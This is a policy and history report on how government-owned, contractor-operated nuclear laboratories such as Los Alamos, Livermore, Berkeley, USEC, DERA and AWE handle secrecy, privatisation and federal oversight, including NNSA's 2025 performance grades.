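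Two classification measures came in years when laboratories also changed operators. Sandia and the naval laboratory at Knolls changed operators in 1993, the year of O'Leary's announcement, but her programme covered the whole department, and its main scientific release was at Livermore, where the operator had not changed. DOE's present classification regulation dates from 2018, the year Triad took over Los Alamos, but it applies to every laboratory.

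### The release of laser fusion

In laser fusion, lasers compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy. The method might one day generate electricity, but it involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb, so the government kept much of the research secret.

The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) lists the releases by year. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission released the basic idea of using a laser to compress a pellet of uniform material, and in 1974 it released work on pellets with several layers. In a more sensitive method, beams heat a small hollow container called a hohlraum, and the radiation trapped inside compresses the fuel. DOE acknowledged in 1979 that some targets worked this way. By 1990 scientists could describe possible hohlraum shapes and publish approved sketches, but without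 dimensions.

The 1993 decision opened everything about hohlraums and fuel capsules below certain temperatures and sizes, and then listed exceptions, whereas earlier releases had mostly listed the facts that scientists could discuss. The exceptions included experiments that imitated a particular weapon and most results from secret computer codes. In *Openness*, her speech announcing the programme, O'Leary (1993) estimated that the department was releasing 80 percent of the information from this research. The department withheld the rest because it might help someone build a bomb.

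She also said that the laboratory directors had asked for the change, as had Edward Teller, the physicist who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb and the Livermore laboratory. The department's own classification office had concluded in August 1992, before Clinton's election, that much of its information no longer needed to be secret. Foreign competition added to the pressure. According to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994), DOE noted in its announcement that researchers abroad were publishing results that American scientists had often reached earlier but could not make public.

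The operator's employees helped bring about the release, but they had to ask the government for it. Neither the university nor Teller, despite his fame, could open the research without DOE's approval.

O'Leary's programme also led to a review of everything the department kept secret. Albert Narath, a former head of Sandia, chaired it, and its working groups divided up the 50 or so headquarters classification guides. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) explains that secrets that depend on someone's decision, such as the date of a weapons shipment, last longer because foreign scientists cannot work them out, whereas any skilled physicist with the right equipment can discover a fact of nature. By that reasoning, the government was likely to lose control of information about laser fusion once other countries took it up.

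Steven Aftergood, who followed nuclear secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives O'Leary more of the credit. In a book review for FAS, he called her programme the biggest break in the history of nuclear secrecy since the first official account of the atomic bomb in 1945, and concluded that "it matters who is in charge". Aftergood advocated openness and had been peripherally involved in the programme, but he points out that later secretaries did not continue her work, which supports his view. Laser fusion research would probably have been declassified eventually, given the partial releases since 1972 and the work abroad, but O'Leary seems to have decided how much came out at once and how soon.

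### The tightening of 1998 and 1999

The tightening began before the Wen Ho Lee scandal at Los Alamos. In 1998 officials reported finding nuclear weapons information in old government files due for automatic release, and Congress suspended such releases until the administration had a plan to prevent accidental disclosures. After the scandal, Congress extended the checks to files already public. Energy Secretary Richardson changed the rules on computer security, declassification and foreign visits.

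The Belfer Center's *Secrecy Versus Openness* records a workshop on the effects, held at Harvard in November 1999. Bryan Siebert, who ran DOE's declassification office, reported that laboratory scientists were publishing fewer unclassified papers. He said many were afraid of the new procedures because it had become hard to tell what they could discuss in public. Narath objected to the stricter use of export rules, under which talking about controlled technology in front of a foreigner could count as exporting it, even at a conference in the United States. He thought the department was returning to Cold War methods, though he conceded that security had become somewhat sloppy.

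John Deutch, a former Director of Central Intelligence, thought the laboratories were attractive targets for spies and that their directors had paid too little attention to security. But he doubted that lie-detector tests and limits on foreign visitors would do much good.

This testimony comes from people with strong views, and Siebert gives no figures for the claim about publications. The evidence is clearer that the university did not choose the new measures. Pelfrey recounts that the university's own advisory council on the laboratories warned against Richardson's widespread lie-detector tests. The workshop also heard that the security upgrades, which followed a federal scare about weapons secrets, were making research harder even at laboratories that did no classified work.

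The tightening mainly slowed new releases. The Department of Energy (DOE) sent 47 of its declassifiers to the National Archives to recheck files that were already public, with no extra funding, which left fewer people for other reviews. DOE noted in 2001 that declassification had fallen sharply after the large batch it published in January 1999. The scandal may not explain the whole decline. By that January, DOE had already approved about 90 percent of what Narath's review recommended releasing, so it had already made most of the easier decisions.

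### The reports that Los Alamos took offline

In 1997 Los Alamos began putting thousands of unclassified reports on the web, covering fifty years of nuclear science, in a project called the Library Without Walls. After September 2001 it took them down. *Lost and Found* (2004), a Secrecy News bulletin by Aftergood, mentions two of the withdrawn titles. One was a 1967 review of accidents in which nuclear material had started an uncontrolled chain reaction. The other traced the origin of the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why no extraterrestrials had visited Earth.

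It is hard to establish who ordered the end of public access to Los Alamos reports. A thread on an engineering forum, *Restrict Access to LANL Reports due to 911?* (2001), reproduces part of a notice from the laboratory's library, which said it could not release any reports to the public "until further clarification is received from NNSA". The thread was active on 6 November 2001, but FAS's *Los Alamos Technical Reports and Publications* dates the end of public access to 2002. Perhaps the library stopped handing out reports first and the web collection closed some months later.

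The notice suggests that the laboratory was waiting for the government's decision, but it does not show whether NNSA had ordered the stop or managers at Los Alamos had acted first as a precaution. The managers had reason to be careful so soon after the scandals, and federal bodies were setting an example. Government Executive's *Energy pulls sensitive nuclear information from the Web* (2001) lists the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among those that had already removed material from their websites.

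Unlike the other cases, this one involves reports that became hard to get without being classified. According to the Trinity Atomic Web Site's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Publications (no longer) On-line*, the public could still search the library's catalogue, but the links worked only for "selected government agencies". If managers at Los Alamos did act on their own, an operator can limit what outsiders read without having the power to classify it.

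The withdrawal largely failed because two independent researchers, Gregory Walker and Carey Sublette, had copied most of the collection, nearly ten gigabytes. FAS posted indexes and began to put the unclassified reports back online.

### One university, two laboratories

The University of California also runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Berkeley and Livermore began as one institution, the Radiation Laboratory, which Ernest Lawrence founded in 1931. The government pays for both, and the university ran both alone until 2007. But Livermore designs nuclear weapons, while Berkeley does no classified research.

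Berkeley did secret work on the atomic bomb during the war. Its scientists developed a way to separate the uranium needed for the bomb, and Oppenheimer's group began designing the weapon there before moving to Los Alamos. According to Kahn's history of the laboratory, *Our History* (1989), 70 percent of its contracted work between 1946 and 1949 was nonmilitary. Some military research therefore continued, but Berkeley was already turning to basic science.

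The Atomic Energy Commission set up Livermore in 1952 as a branch of the Radiation Laboratory. Livermore took on weapons and most other applied work, which let Berkeley concentrate on basic nuclear science. Kahn writes that this division led to the "diminishment and ultimate elimination" of classified research at Berkeley.

Kahn does not say when the classified research at Berkeley ended, and it seems to have faded out over some years. There is no sign that it ended because the university's Regents separated the two laboratories in 1971, an administrative change that its faculty committee under Paul Zinner had recommended the year before. The research had certainly stopped by the mid-1990s, when a committee of the University of California Academic Senate left Berkeley out of its review of the weapons laboratories because Berkeley did no classified or weapons research.

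Berkeley Lab's *Controlled and Prohibited Information Categories* (2021) forbids staff to create, read or store classified information at the lab, even if it has leaked and is publicly available. Anyone who comes across such information must stop work and report it. The policy also bans unclassified information about naval reactors and certain sensitive details of nuclear facilities.

The University of California ran both Berkeley and Livermore, but only Berkeley opened. Neither the university's academic habits nor government ownership was therefore enough to determine whether a laboratory was secret. Secrecy depended on whether the laboratory did weapons work, and the commission decided where that work would go.

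The comparison is imperfect because the university's presence may have influenced where the commission sent weapons work. Berkeley was mostly nonmilitary before Livermore existed, and professors from the adjacent campus make up a good part of its scientific staff, which probably made it a poor home for weapons research. The university still has some influence on openness at Berkeley. Its rules forbid discrimination by nationality in fundamental research, so unless its managers approve an exception, the laboratory refuses information that foreigners may not see. An operator can therefore help keep open research open, although it cannot release weapons secrets.

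Livermore worked on Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered ramjet engine. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission released the information on Pluto, and with it the remaining secret technology from military reactor programmes that had not led to working military systems. The commission left its policy on naval reactors unchanged because the Navy was using them. Livermore's weapons designs also stayed secret. The same operator ran the work on the ramjet, the lasers and the bombs, but the government decided how secret each should be according to its military use.

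### Other open laboratories

Many contractor-run laboratories do open science. W. Kenneth Davis worked for the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s and was later Deputy Secretary of Energy. He recalls in *GOCO History in DOE* that the commission's growing interest in civilian uses of nuclear energy changed the character of most of its original laboratories. The exceptions were Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which continued to work mainly on weapons. Most of the others kept their contractors as they moved to civilian research, so the government could make a laboratory more open without giving up contractor operation.

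Fermilab, near Chicago, and Stanford's SLAC are also open laboratories, both devoted to particle physics. Berkeley's physicists helped build large detectors for both. They are evidence that a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory need not be secret. However, they cannot be used to explain why a secret laboratory opens up, because they were built for basic physics and had no weapons programme to give up.

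The secret laboratories have had equally varied operators, including universities, engineering firms and a telephone company, and none of them changed the secrecy rules. But these are only a handful of institutions, and they all answer to one department under one law, the Atomic Energy Act. Operators might have more say over secrecy in another country, or at an American agency that the act doesn't cover.

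Outsiders also cannot tell whether the secret share of Livermore's work has grown or shrunk since 1993, because they can count only the papers it publishes. Berkeley's openness applies to the laboratory more than to the people who work there. The University of California's *Performance of Classified Research*, a chapter of a partly outdated university manual, says that faculty may advise outside contractors on classified projects. A Berkeley professor could therefore spend part of the week on secret work elsewhere while the laboratory remained completely open.

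## Has a government ever given up a laboratory or plant of this kind?

The American and British governments have sold, closed or split several nuclear and defence establishments, but neither appears to have sold one that designs nuclear weapons. The United States sold its uranium enrichment business to private shareholders in 1998. Britain split its defence research agency in 2001 and sold most of the larger part over the next few years. In both sales the government kept the most sensitive work.

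Los Alamos, Livermore and the naval laboratories cannot settle the question by themselves, because people study them partly for having stayed in government hands. A fairer test must also include establishments that left government ownership, came close to leaving it, or closed.

### The uranium business that DOE sold and the plants it kept

Most power reactors need uranium with more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and bombs need far more. The American government enriched uranium at two large plants, one in Paducah, Kentucky, and the other, known as Portsmouth, in Piketon, Ohio. In 1992, Congress transferred the enrichment work to a new government corporation, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). USEC leased its facilities from the Department of Energy (DOE), which remained the owner, according to DOE's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Transition*.

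Four years later Congress ordered the corporation's sale in the USEC Privatization Act, part of a spending law (U.S. Congress, *Section 204 and Titles III and IV of the Departments of Veterans*, 1996). The buyers would get the uranium stocks, equipment, contracts, cash and records, along with the lease of the two plants and the sole right to renew it, but not the plants themselves. DOE remained responsible for cleaning up any contamination from before July 1993, when the lease began. The sale took place through a public share offering on 28 July 1998, according to a USEC filing.

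The act barred DOE from leasing the company any facilities needed to make highly enriched uranium, which it defines as uranium containing 20 percent or more uranium-235. DOE could let the company use those facilities for other purposes. Enrichment methods also count as Restricted Data, whoever owns the business that uses them. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2015), a review by the auditors who work for Congress, records that USEC, the company that bought the business, and its subsidiaries later paid DOE fees for access to restricted data on centrifuges, a newer way to enrich uranium.

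After the sale, USEC rather than the government decided where to enrich uranium and for how long. It stopped enrichment at Portsmouth within a few years, and from 2001 DOE paid it to maintain the idle plant. In May 2013, fifteen years after the sale, it stopped enrichment at Paducah, the last operating plant, for commercial reasons, although Congress had made the plants' continued operation one of the aims of the sale. Until then, according to DOE, USEC was the only enrichment company that could supply the uranium the department needed to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of nuclear weapons.

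The government kept dealing with USEC after selling it. GAO counted 23 transactions between the two from the sale to July 2015. In one, DOE paid USEC to guard highly enriched uranium that the department was storing at Portsmouth. According to World Nuclear News' *DoE uranium transfers in question*, DOE's uranium transfers in 2012 and 2013 also provided the company with operating cash, and GAO questioned whether the transfers were legal.

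USEC gave DOE the required two years' notice on the Paducah lease in August 2013. It hoped to return some areas sooner, but ExchangeMonitor's *DOE and USEC at Odds Over How to Return Paducah Plant* (2014) reports that the company warned investors DOE might lack the money to take them back promptly. USEC went through bankruptcy in 2014 and renamed itself Centrus Energy. The whole plant returned to DOE on 21 October 2014, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account of the closure.

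DOE could easily recover the plants because it had never sold them, but by then they were a sixty-year-old complex that it had to decontaminate and demolish. Nuclear Engineering International reports that DOE hired Fluor Federal Services, a sister company of the naval laboratories' operator, to start the work.

### The plan to turn the laboratories into corporations

While Congress was preparing to sell USEC, a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, proposed something similar for DOE's laboratories. Galvin cited USEC as a precedent, according to APS News' *Galvin Commission Proposes "Bold" Alternative for DOE Labs* (1995).

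The task force had studied ten laboratories and thought that DOE's supervision was suffocating them. The Department of Energy's *The Governance and Organization Issue*, the task force's chapter on management, recommends moving the laboratories to one or more nonprofit corporations. The President would appoint the trustees, who would choose the managers. DOE would become a customer, buying results at an agreed price without telling the laboratories how to produce them. The corporation might lease the sites or own them.

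This was the boldest official plan for giving up the laboratories. It would have ended government direction of them, and perhaps government ownership too. But the task force was willing to leave out weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos and Livermore, although some members thought including them would work.

The task force expected the change to make the laboratories 20 to 50 percent more effective. It had asked their staff how much could be saved, and the lowest answer was 10 percent. These answers are a weak basis for a forecast because the staff were guessing at the benefits of being supervised less.

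Energy Secretary O'Leary ruled out a "drastic restructuring" before the Galvin report was officially released. The department agreed that its management of the laboratories was broken, but was "not persuaded" that a corporation would be practical in the short term or sustainable in the long term, according to AIP's *DOE Responds to Galvin Report Recommendations* (1995). It set up a Laboratory Operations Board inside the department instead. GAO's *Uncertain Progress in Implementing National Laboratory Reforms* (1998) found that the board could only advise. Most of the officials and experts GAO interviewed credited DOE with reducing its oversight, which probably removed some of the pressure for more radical change.

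Money was another obstacle. The task force wanted federal funding for the corporation to decline over five years, so the laboratories would have had to find other customers quickly, and they had few. The nine largest laboratories spent more than $6 billion in 1997, of which about $1 billion came from outside DOE, mostly from other federal agencies. *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, the article in Issues in Science and Technology that gives these figures, sets out the department's reply to its critics and calls proposals such as Galvin's misdirected or "simply unlikely to succeed". The department was defending its own position, but its figures support it on this point. USEC could sell fuel to power companies around the world, whereas a corporation that owned a physics laboratory would still have depended on Congress for money.

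### Weapons plants that closed

The government has given up sites in the weapons complex that it no longer needed. After the Cold War, DOE stopped making weapon parts at the Mound plant in Ohio and the Pinellas plant in Florida. It moved the production it still wanted to other sites, including Sandia and Los Alamos, and transferred the old plants' property to local bodies for redevelopment.

Contractors had run both plants, and in both cases the government gave up real estate. The weapons work either ended or moved to another government site, so no private owner gained control of it. Similarly, secret research at Berkeley gradually ended after Livermore took over the weapons work.

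### The universities that left

Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) separated themselves from large military laboratories after protests against the Vietnam War. The government had not owned either laboratory, so these are not examples of a state giving up its property, but they show what happens to secret work when the institution responsible for it no longer wants it.

Stanford founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do research for industry. Commercial clients did not pay enough, so the institute turned to the armed services. By 1965, about 64 percent of its revenue came from military contracts, according to figures in Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993). Its projects included studies of counterinsurgency in Thailand and of chemical weapons.

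Many of the protesters wanted Stanford to keep SRI, control it more firmly and end its war research. In April 1969 they occupied a campus electronics laboratory for nine days. A committee of faculty and students proposed a compromise, in which SRI would become independent but accept a ban on certain kinds of work. The institute's staff opposed any restrictions. On 13 May the trustees voted to make SRI independent without restrictions, and in January 1970 they published the terms. SRI would buy itself from the university by paying 1 percent of its yearly revenue until it had paid $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, that would have taken about 43 years.

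Stanford's faculty senate had meanwhile barred most classified research from the campus. One campus laboratory closed that autumn, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. The research the students had objected to continued a few miles away, under managers who no longer answered to the university.

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed the guidance systems for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles and for the Apollo moon landings. After protests in 1969, a university panel recommended keeping the laboratory but shifting its work away from weapons. MIT's governing body then decided that the university should not take on new work on weapons meant for deployment. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, allowed a year to see whether the laboratory could continue under that rule.

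The trial year gave MIT some power over a nuclear weapons programme. The laboratory was preparing to design the guidance system for Trident I, the Navy's next missile, and a university committee had to approve its proposals. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998) recounts that MIT delayed the Trident proposal because it might break the new rule. If MIT had refused, the Navy would have had to find another designer or persuade the laboratory's staff to leave.

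Johnson instead announced in May 1970 that MIT would part with the laboratory, by then named after its founder, Charles Stark Draper. MIT kept its other large defence laboratory, Lincoln, whose programmes complied with the rule. Draper's managers considered selling the laboratory to a defence company or to the employees before settling on an independent nonprofit corporation, which began on 1 July 1973. The government agreed to transfer every contract from MIT to the new corporation. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, was the main official who helped the separation succeed, and later joined Draper's board.

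The state seems to have lost very little. Draper guided the first Trident I test flight in January 1977, and the Navy deployed the missile in October 1979. In 1980 the laboratory's annual report still described guidance for Air Force and Navy strategic systems as its "principal endeavor", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*. *Draper at 25* is the laboratory's own anniversary history and is unlikely to dwell on failures, but the missile programme's record supports its account. The Pentagon may even have gained, because Draper no longer had a parent institution that could object to its work.

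The armed services may also have lost researchers more gradually. The ban ended some of Stanford's classified projects, and professors and students who might once have drifted into secret work on campus now had to go elsewhere to find it. It is hard to know how many the services lost this way. The separations left both universities freer to publish and teach openly, which was part of what the protesters had asked for, but the weapons research they had wanted to stop continued.

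### Britain takes back its warhead factory

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. In 1993 the Ministry of Defence turned it into a GOCO under the Hunting-BRAE consortium. In 1999, after a competition, the ministry awarded a 25-year contract to AWE Management Ltd (Wallace, 2020). By the time the contract ended, Lockheed Martin held 51 percent of that company, and Serco and Jacobs Engineering 24.5 percent each.

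The Ministry of Defence owned all the AWE sites while contractors ran them, and the government held a "golden share" that let it outvote the other shareholders, according to Newbury Today's *Ministry of Defence to manage AWE in government renationalisation*. The ministry didn't wait for the contract to run out. It began to review the alternatives in July 2019 and announced in November 2020 that it would take over AWE plc, the company that employed the staff. The Ministry of Defence (2021) confirmed the change on 1 July 2021.

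The ministry already owned the land, so what it gained was the operating company and closer direction of it. UKGI, which manages the state's shareholdings, helped arrange the transfer. Its *Atomic Weapons Establishment* explains that private shareholders had supervised the company's board under contract, and that the government then recruited its own board. The takeover also brought costs that a contractor might otherwise have disputed. In 2022 the ministry took on a new potential liability by guaranteeing one of AWE's pension schemes, according to a ministerial statement by Quin (2022).

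Wallace said the change would simplify the ministry's relationship with AWE and make it easier to invest in the warhead programme. *No Go for GOCO*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, agreed that the old model had clear flaws but warned that public ownership would not necessarily fix them. DOE has replaced disappointing operators with new ones, whereas Britain dropped the contractor system at AWE altogether and brought the weapons work closer to the state.

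### Britain sells most of its defence research agency

The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) was a government body with government staff, so it was not a GOCO. But it is the best example of a state splitting up a secret laboratory and selling the part it could spare.

DERA was short of money. The ministry's research budget fell by more than 40 percent in real terms between 1992 and 1998, and DERA's managers proposed bringing in private capital. The ministry first favoured selling nearly all of DERA, but dropped that plan in May 1999, mainly because the US Department of Defense was worried about privatising sensitive parts, such as those that worked with foreign laboratories. DERA held some secrets that came from an ally, and Britain could not comfortably sell it without that ally's confidence. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) covers this history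 in detail.

The ministry settled on a split, keeping about a quarter of the staff, including those in the most sensitive areas, in a government body called the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The rest went into a company named QinetiQ, and the two bodies separated on 1 July 2001. A minister later explained in Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, that the ministry had kept work that "could not easily be transferred to the private sector".

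Dividing the staff was simpler than dividing what they knew. DERA held about 148,000 records of intellectual property, and officials had to work out where each had come from:

- Material that DERA had produced itself could go to QinetiQ if the division that used it was going there.
- Material from international projects mostly went to Dstl.
- QinetiQ could keep material from other defence companies only if it needed it for continuing work for the ministry.

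Most of this sorting took about eight months. Defence companies had often given DERA their designs freely because they regarded it as part of the ministry. They now faced a competitor that had seen those designs. Many of the descriptions in the records were too vague for the companies to check the results of the sorting. They complained, but by 2007 none had gone to court.

The ministry sold QinetiQ in stages. In February 2003 the American investment firm Carlyle bought 33.8 percent, and managers and employees bought 3.7 percent. QinetiQ joined the stock market in February 2006, and by late 2007 the ministry held only 19 percent. The ten most senior managers had invested a total of £537,250, and their shares were worth £107 million at the flotation. The National Audit Office thought this was a bigger incentive than they had needed, and that the government might have got a better price from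 Carlyle.

Private owners now directed most of QinetiQ's business, but the ministry kept some powers through a special share. It could veto a contract or transaction that would give someone unacceptable influence over the company, and it retained a say over assets that mattered to national defence. QinetiQ advised the ministry on what to buy and might also want to sell to it, a conflict of interest that had troubled the US Air Force's missile programme in the 1950s. QinetiQ had to declare such conflicts and separate the teams involved. If that was not enough, and the ministry had no other source of advice, it could make QinetiQ withdraw its bid.

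The House of Commons Defence Committee had concluded that the risks of the split outweighed its benefits. Six years after the split, the National Audit Office found that the safeguards seemed to be working, but expected them to become harder to maintain as QinetiQ took on more customers.

### When a government can let go

| Case | Ownership | Direction | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI, 1970 | Passed from Stanford to SRI | Left Stanford; the military remained a customer | Stayed with the government |
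| Draper, 1973 | Passed from MIT to the laboratory | Left MIT; the military remained the main customer | Stayed with the government |
| Mound and Pinellas, 1990s | Sites passed to local bodies | Weapons work ended or moved to other government sites | Stayed with the government |
| USEC, 1998 | Business sold, plants only leased | Passed to the company | Stayed with the government |
| DERA, from 2001 | About three-quarters went to QinetiQ, which the ministry then mostly sold | Passed to QinetiQ, subject to vetoes | Most sensitive work stayed with the government |
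| AWE, 2021 | Sites stayed with the ministry, which also took the operating company | Moved closer to the government | Stayed with the government |

The government gave up less control over secrecy than over other aspects of these facilities. The evidence is strongest for USEC, which had to pay for access to restricted data. It is less direct for the other cases, where it rests on the fact that the government kept the sensitive work or remained the customer for it.

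Both businesses that governments sold had a commercial market. USEC supplied power companies, and QinetiQ could expand into civil work and American defence. DOE's laboratories had no comparable customers when Galvin proposed to release them. But a company that depends on sales may later close a plant that the government would have kept open.

The sellers could also withhold the secrets they most wanted to protect. DOE kept the facilities for highly enriched uranium, and the British ministry kept a quarter of DERA. But DOE went on storing bomb-grade uranium at a privately run plant, and the sorting of DERA's records left other companies unsure what QinetiQ knew.

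A state can probably give up a site most easily once the site's mission has ended, though it also gives up the least this way. It doesn't have to find a market for the site's old work or a buyer for its secrets. DOE closed Mound and Pinellas because it could do without them, and local bodies wanted the land and buildings.

These conditions make a sale possible, and money seems to have been much of the motive for selling. In 1998 the British government included £250 million from the sale of DERA in its spending plans, two years before it had decided which parts to sell. Congress wanted the sale of USEC to raise as much as possible while keeping the business viable and the plants running.

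Six cases from two countries are too few to establish a rule, and the conditions come from the same cases they are meant to explain. The conditions also fit the laboratories that governments kept. Los Alamos and Livermore have no commercial market for their main product because the law forbids one. Their most important results are secret, and the government still wants nuclear weapons. A state would have kept such laboratories under almost any kind of contract, so the fact that they remain in government hands is weak evidence about whether a government would keep a laboratory with paying customers.

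## How much control does the government have in practice?

The government decides what its weapons laboratories work on, how much their operators earn and how long the operators keep their contracts. It has less control over what it learns about the work, because most of that information comes from the laboratories themselves. Critics who complain that officials cannot really judge what they are paying for seem largely right, as do people at the laboratories who complain that the same officials interfere in trivial matters.

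### What officials have to take on trust

Nearly all of the few Americans who know how to design a nuclear weapon work for the laboratories. An NNSA official can easily see whether a component arrived on time, but has a harder time knowing what to do when the designers want more tests. In its evaluation of Livermore for the 2025 fiscal year, NNSA worried that the laboratory's "conservative approach" to testing the W87-1, a new warhead, could raise costs, and called for a careful review. NNSA would presumably have told the laboratory to drop the tests if it had been sure they were unnecessary.

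The laboratories also advise on weapons that they may later be paid to develop. NNSA praised Livermore's help with a study of a nuclear-armed cruise missile for the Navy. Los Alamos helped draw up a schedule for making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, through 2050. Few others could do these studies, but a laboratory that depends on weapons work is not a neutral judge of how much of it the country needs. A laboratory may also have allies in Congress who can protect its budget, although such support can be lost, as the University of California lost Senator Domenici's.

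Operators also report their own faults. Under DOE's *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2016), federal overseers draw on each operator's assurance system, the audits and self-assessments it uses to check its own work. This saves effort if the operator checks honestly and well. At Los Alamos, NNSA found that it could not consistently rely on Triad's system. It also found that Triad had been late in telling local federal staff about drone incursions, an impaired security officer and details of unplanned releases that had to be reported to the state. Livermore's self-assessments were incomplete, and its security staff were slow to escalate incidents.

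GAO, Congress's auditor, has had DOE's management of contractors on its High Risk List of federal programmes vulnerable to waste or in need of reform since 1990 (GAO, 2026). According to an older GAO summary, improvements elsewhere in the department narrowed the listing to contracts and major projects (those over $750 million) at NNSA and the office that cleans up old nuclear sites. DOE has a poor record of fixing the problems GAO finds. By spring 2025, it had carried out three of GAO's 27 priority recommendations from June 2024 (GAO, 2025).

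The 2026 review looked at the assurance systems of cleanup contractors at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos. Its main finding was that DOE had never defined what makes such a system effective (Camden 2026, *GAO Urges DOE to Address Nuclear Cleanup Contractor Oversight Recommendations*). Federal staff at Hanford rated the contractor's system "effective", although a review there found that nearly 40 percent of the high-priority issues sampled had been closed improperly or documented badly. These contractors are separate from the operators of the weapons laboratories, but DOE inspectors found a similar problem across nine sites in 2024, when they judged that contractors had mismanaged a quarter of a sample of about 4,000 safety issues.

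DOE also has fewer people to do the checking. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2025) reported that the department's workforce shrank by more than 3,500 in 2025. It is unclear how many of those jobs involved supervising weapons laboratories. The cleanup office's staff fell by a third between fiscal 2023 and 2025.

### The complaint about interference

Livermore needed permission from NNSA's local office to run high-temperature furnaces overnight. Once it had permission, it saved 2,520 hours of work in three months. Although the laboratory costs billions of dollars, the same federal evaluation records an expected saving of $10,000 a year from a new iPad system for security officers' fitness records.

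The National Research Council's committee heard many such stories in 2013, and two larger reviews soon reached similar conclusions. Congress set up the first, under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's strategic nuclear forces. Their panel took evidence from officials and operators, visited sites and compared NNSA with organisations it considered well run, including Naval Reactors. In *A New Foundation for the Nuclear Enterprise* (2014), the panel concluded that the reform that created NNSA had failed. It found that overlapping staffs at DOE and NNSA had blurred who was responsible for what, and that relations with the operators had become dysfunctional, with officials checking individual transactions more than results. The panel wanted the Secretary of Energy to take clear charge of the nuclear work again,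 and it wanted fixed fees instead of fees based on annual grades. NNSA still uses the grades.

For the second review, a commission led by Jared Cohon and T. J. Glauthier visited all seventeen DOE laboratories and published *Securing America's Future* in 2015. The commission found that more than fifty earlier reports had examined the laboratories over four decades, often with much the same advice. Like many of those reports, it recommended that the government decide what work it wants and leave the laboratories more freedom in how to do it.

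Both reviews relied heavily on testimony from people inside the system, who probably disliked being supervised. Augustine's former company was also running Sandia at the time. Still, it is hard to dismiss so many reviews over so many years as contractors' complaints.

The two complaints, that NNSA interferes too much and that it knows too little, could both be true. An official who cannot judge a warhead design can still judge an expense claim or a furnace schedule, so officials may concentrate their supervision on what is easiest to check. Naval Reactors largely avoids this problem because its own engineers can judge the designs.

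### How NNSA graded the laboratories in 2025

Each year NNSA sets goals for the operator and assigns each a share of the performance fee. It then grades the results and pays accordingly. These are the grades from the Los Alamos and Livermore evaluations for the year that ended on 30 September 2025.

| Goal | Los Alamos: fee available | Los Alamos: share earned | Livermore: fee available | Livermore: share earned |
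|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $10.0 million | 90% | $20.4 million | 93% |
| Global nuclear security | $2.8 million | 93% | $5.1 million | 95% |
| Science and technology | $2.8 million | 98% | $5.1 million | 98% |
| Safety, security and business operations | $4.3 million | 85% | $7.7 million | 76% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.3 million | 75% | $5.1 million | 90% |
| Leadership | $4.3 million | 93% | $7.7 million | 95% |
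| Total | $28.5 million | 89% | $51.1 million | 91% |

Triad earned about $25.2 million on top of its fixed fee and received an overall rating of "very good". Livermore's operator earned about $46.6 million and was rated "excellent".

Some of NNSA's goals were specific. NNSA told Triad to get the Los Alamos plutonium facility ready to run around the clock four days a week, and told Livermore to move its new supercomputer, El Capitan, onto the classified network by the end of September. Both did so. NNSA can also stop work. In July 2025 it paused some of its plutonium oxide work, which delayed Triad's installation of equipment for future production.

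Federal direction extended well beyond weapons. Livermore's managers changed staffing and policies on diversity and gender to comply with new executive orders, and worked to remove external references to climate change. NNSA recorded this as prompt action under the leadership goal. Although the managers were not federal employees, the President's orders applied to them through the operator.

The faults were mostly in how Los Alamos did its work. Triad carried out only five of ten planned experiments at one of its main weapons-testing facilities. Workers at the plutonium facility kept tearing the gloves they use to handle radioactive material, and weak control of electrical hazards led to shocks elsewhere on the site. Several construction projects, including a fire station, ran late and over budget. At Livermore, the main criticisms concerned security, such as slow corrections and old, unresolved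 personnel-security problems.

The penalties were small. Triad's poor grade for construction cost it about $1.1 million, and Livermore's lowest grade cost its operator about $1.8 million. NNSA can take far more after a serious accident, as it did in 2014, but an operator probably risks only a small penalty for ordinary delays and overruns. NNSA also bases its grades partly on the operators' own assurance systems. It used Triad's system as evidence in the same report in which it criticised that system as unreliable.

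### Competing or extending

The government's strongest sanction is to replace the operator, but it rarely has the chance. If the National Nuclear Security Administration held one competition every other year, each of its eight sites would face one about every sixteen years. The agency's provisional schedule spaces the competitions less evenly.

| Site | Current contract awarded | Next competition planned (fiscal year) |
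|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | 2008 | 2026 |
| Y-12 | 2013 | 2027 |
| Nevada | 2017 | 2029 |
| Kansas City | 2015 | 2030 |
| Livermore | 2007 | 2032 |
| Sandia | 2016 | 2036 |
| Los Alamos | 2018 | 2038 |
| Pantex | 2024 | None listed; contract could run to 2044 |

NNSA has not decided on the dates for Nevada, Sandia and Los Alamos, and will first ask whether a competition would bring a "meaningful improvement" in cost or performance.

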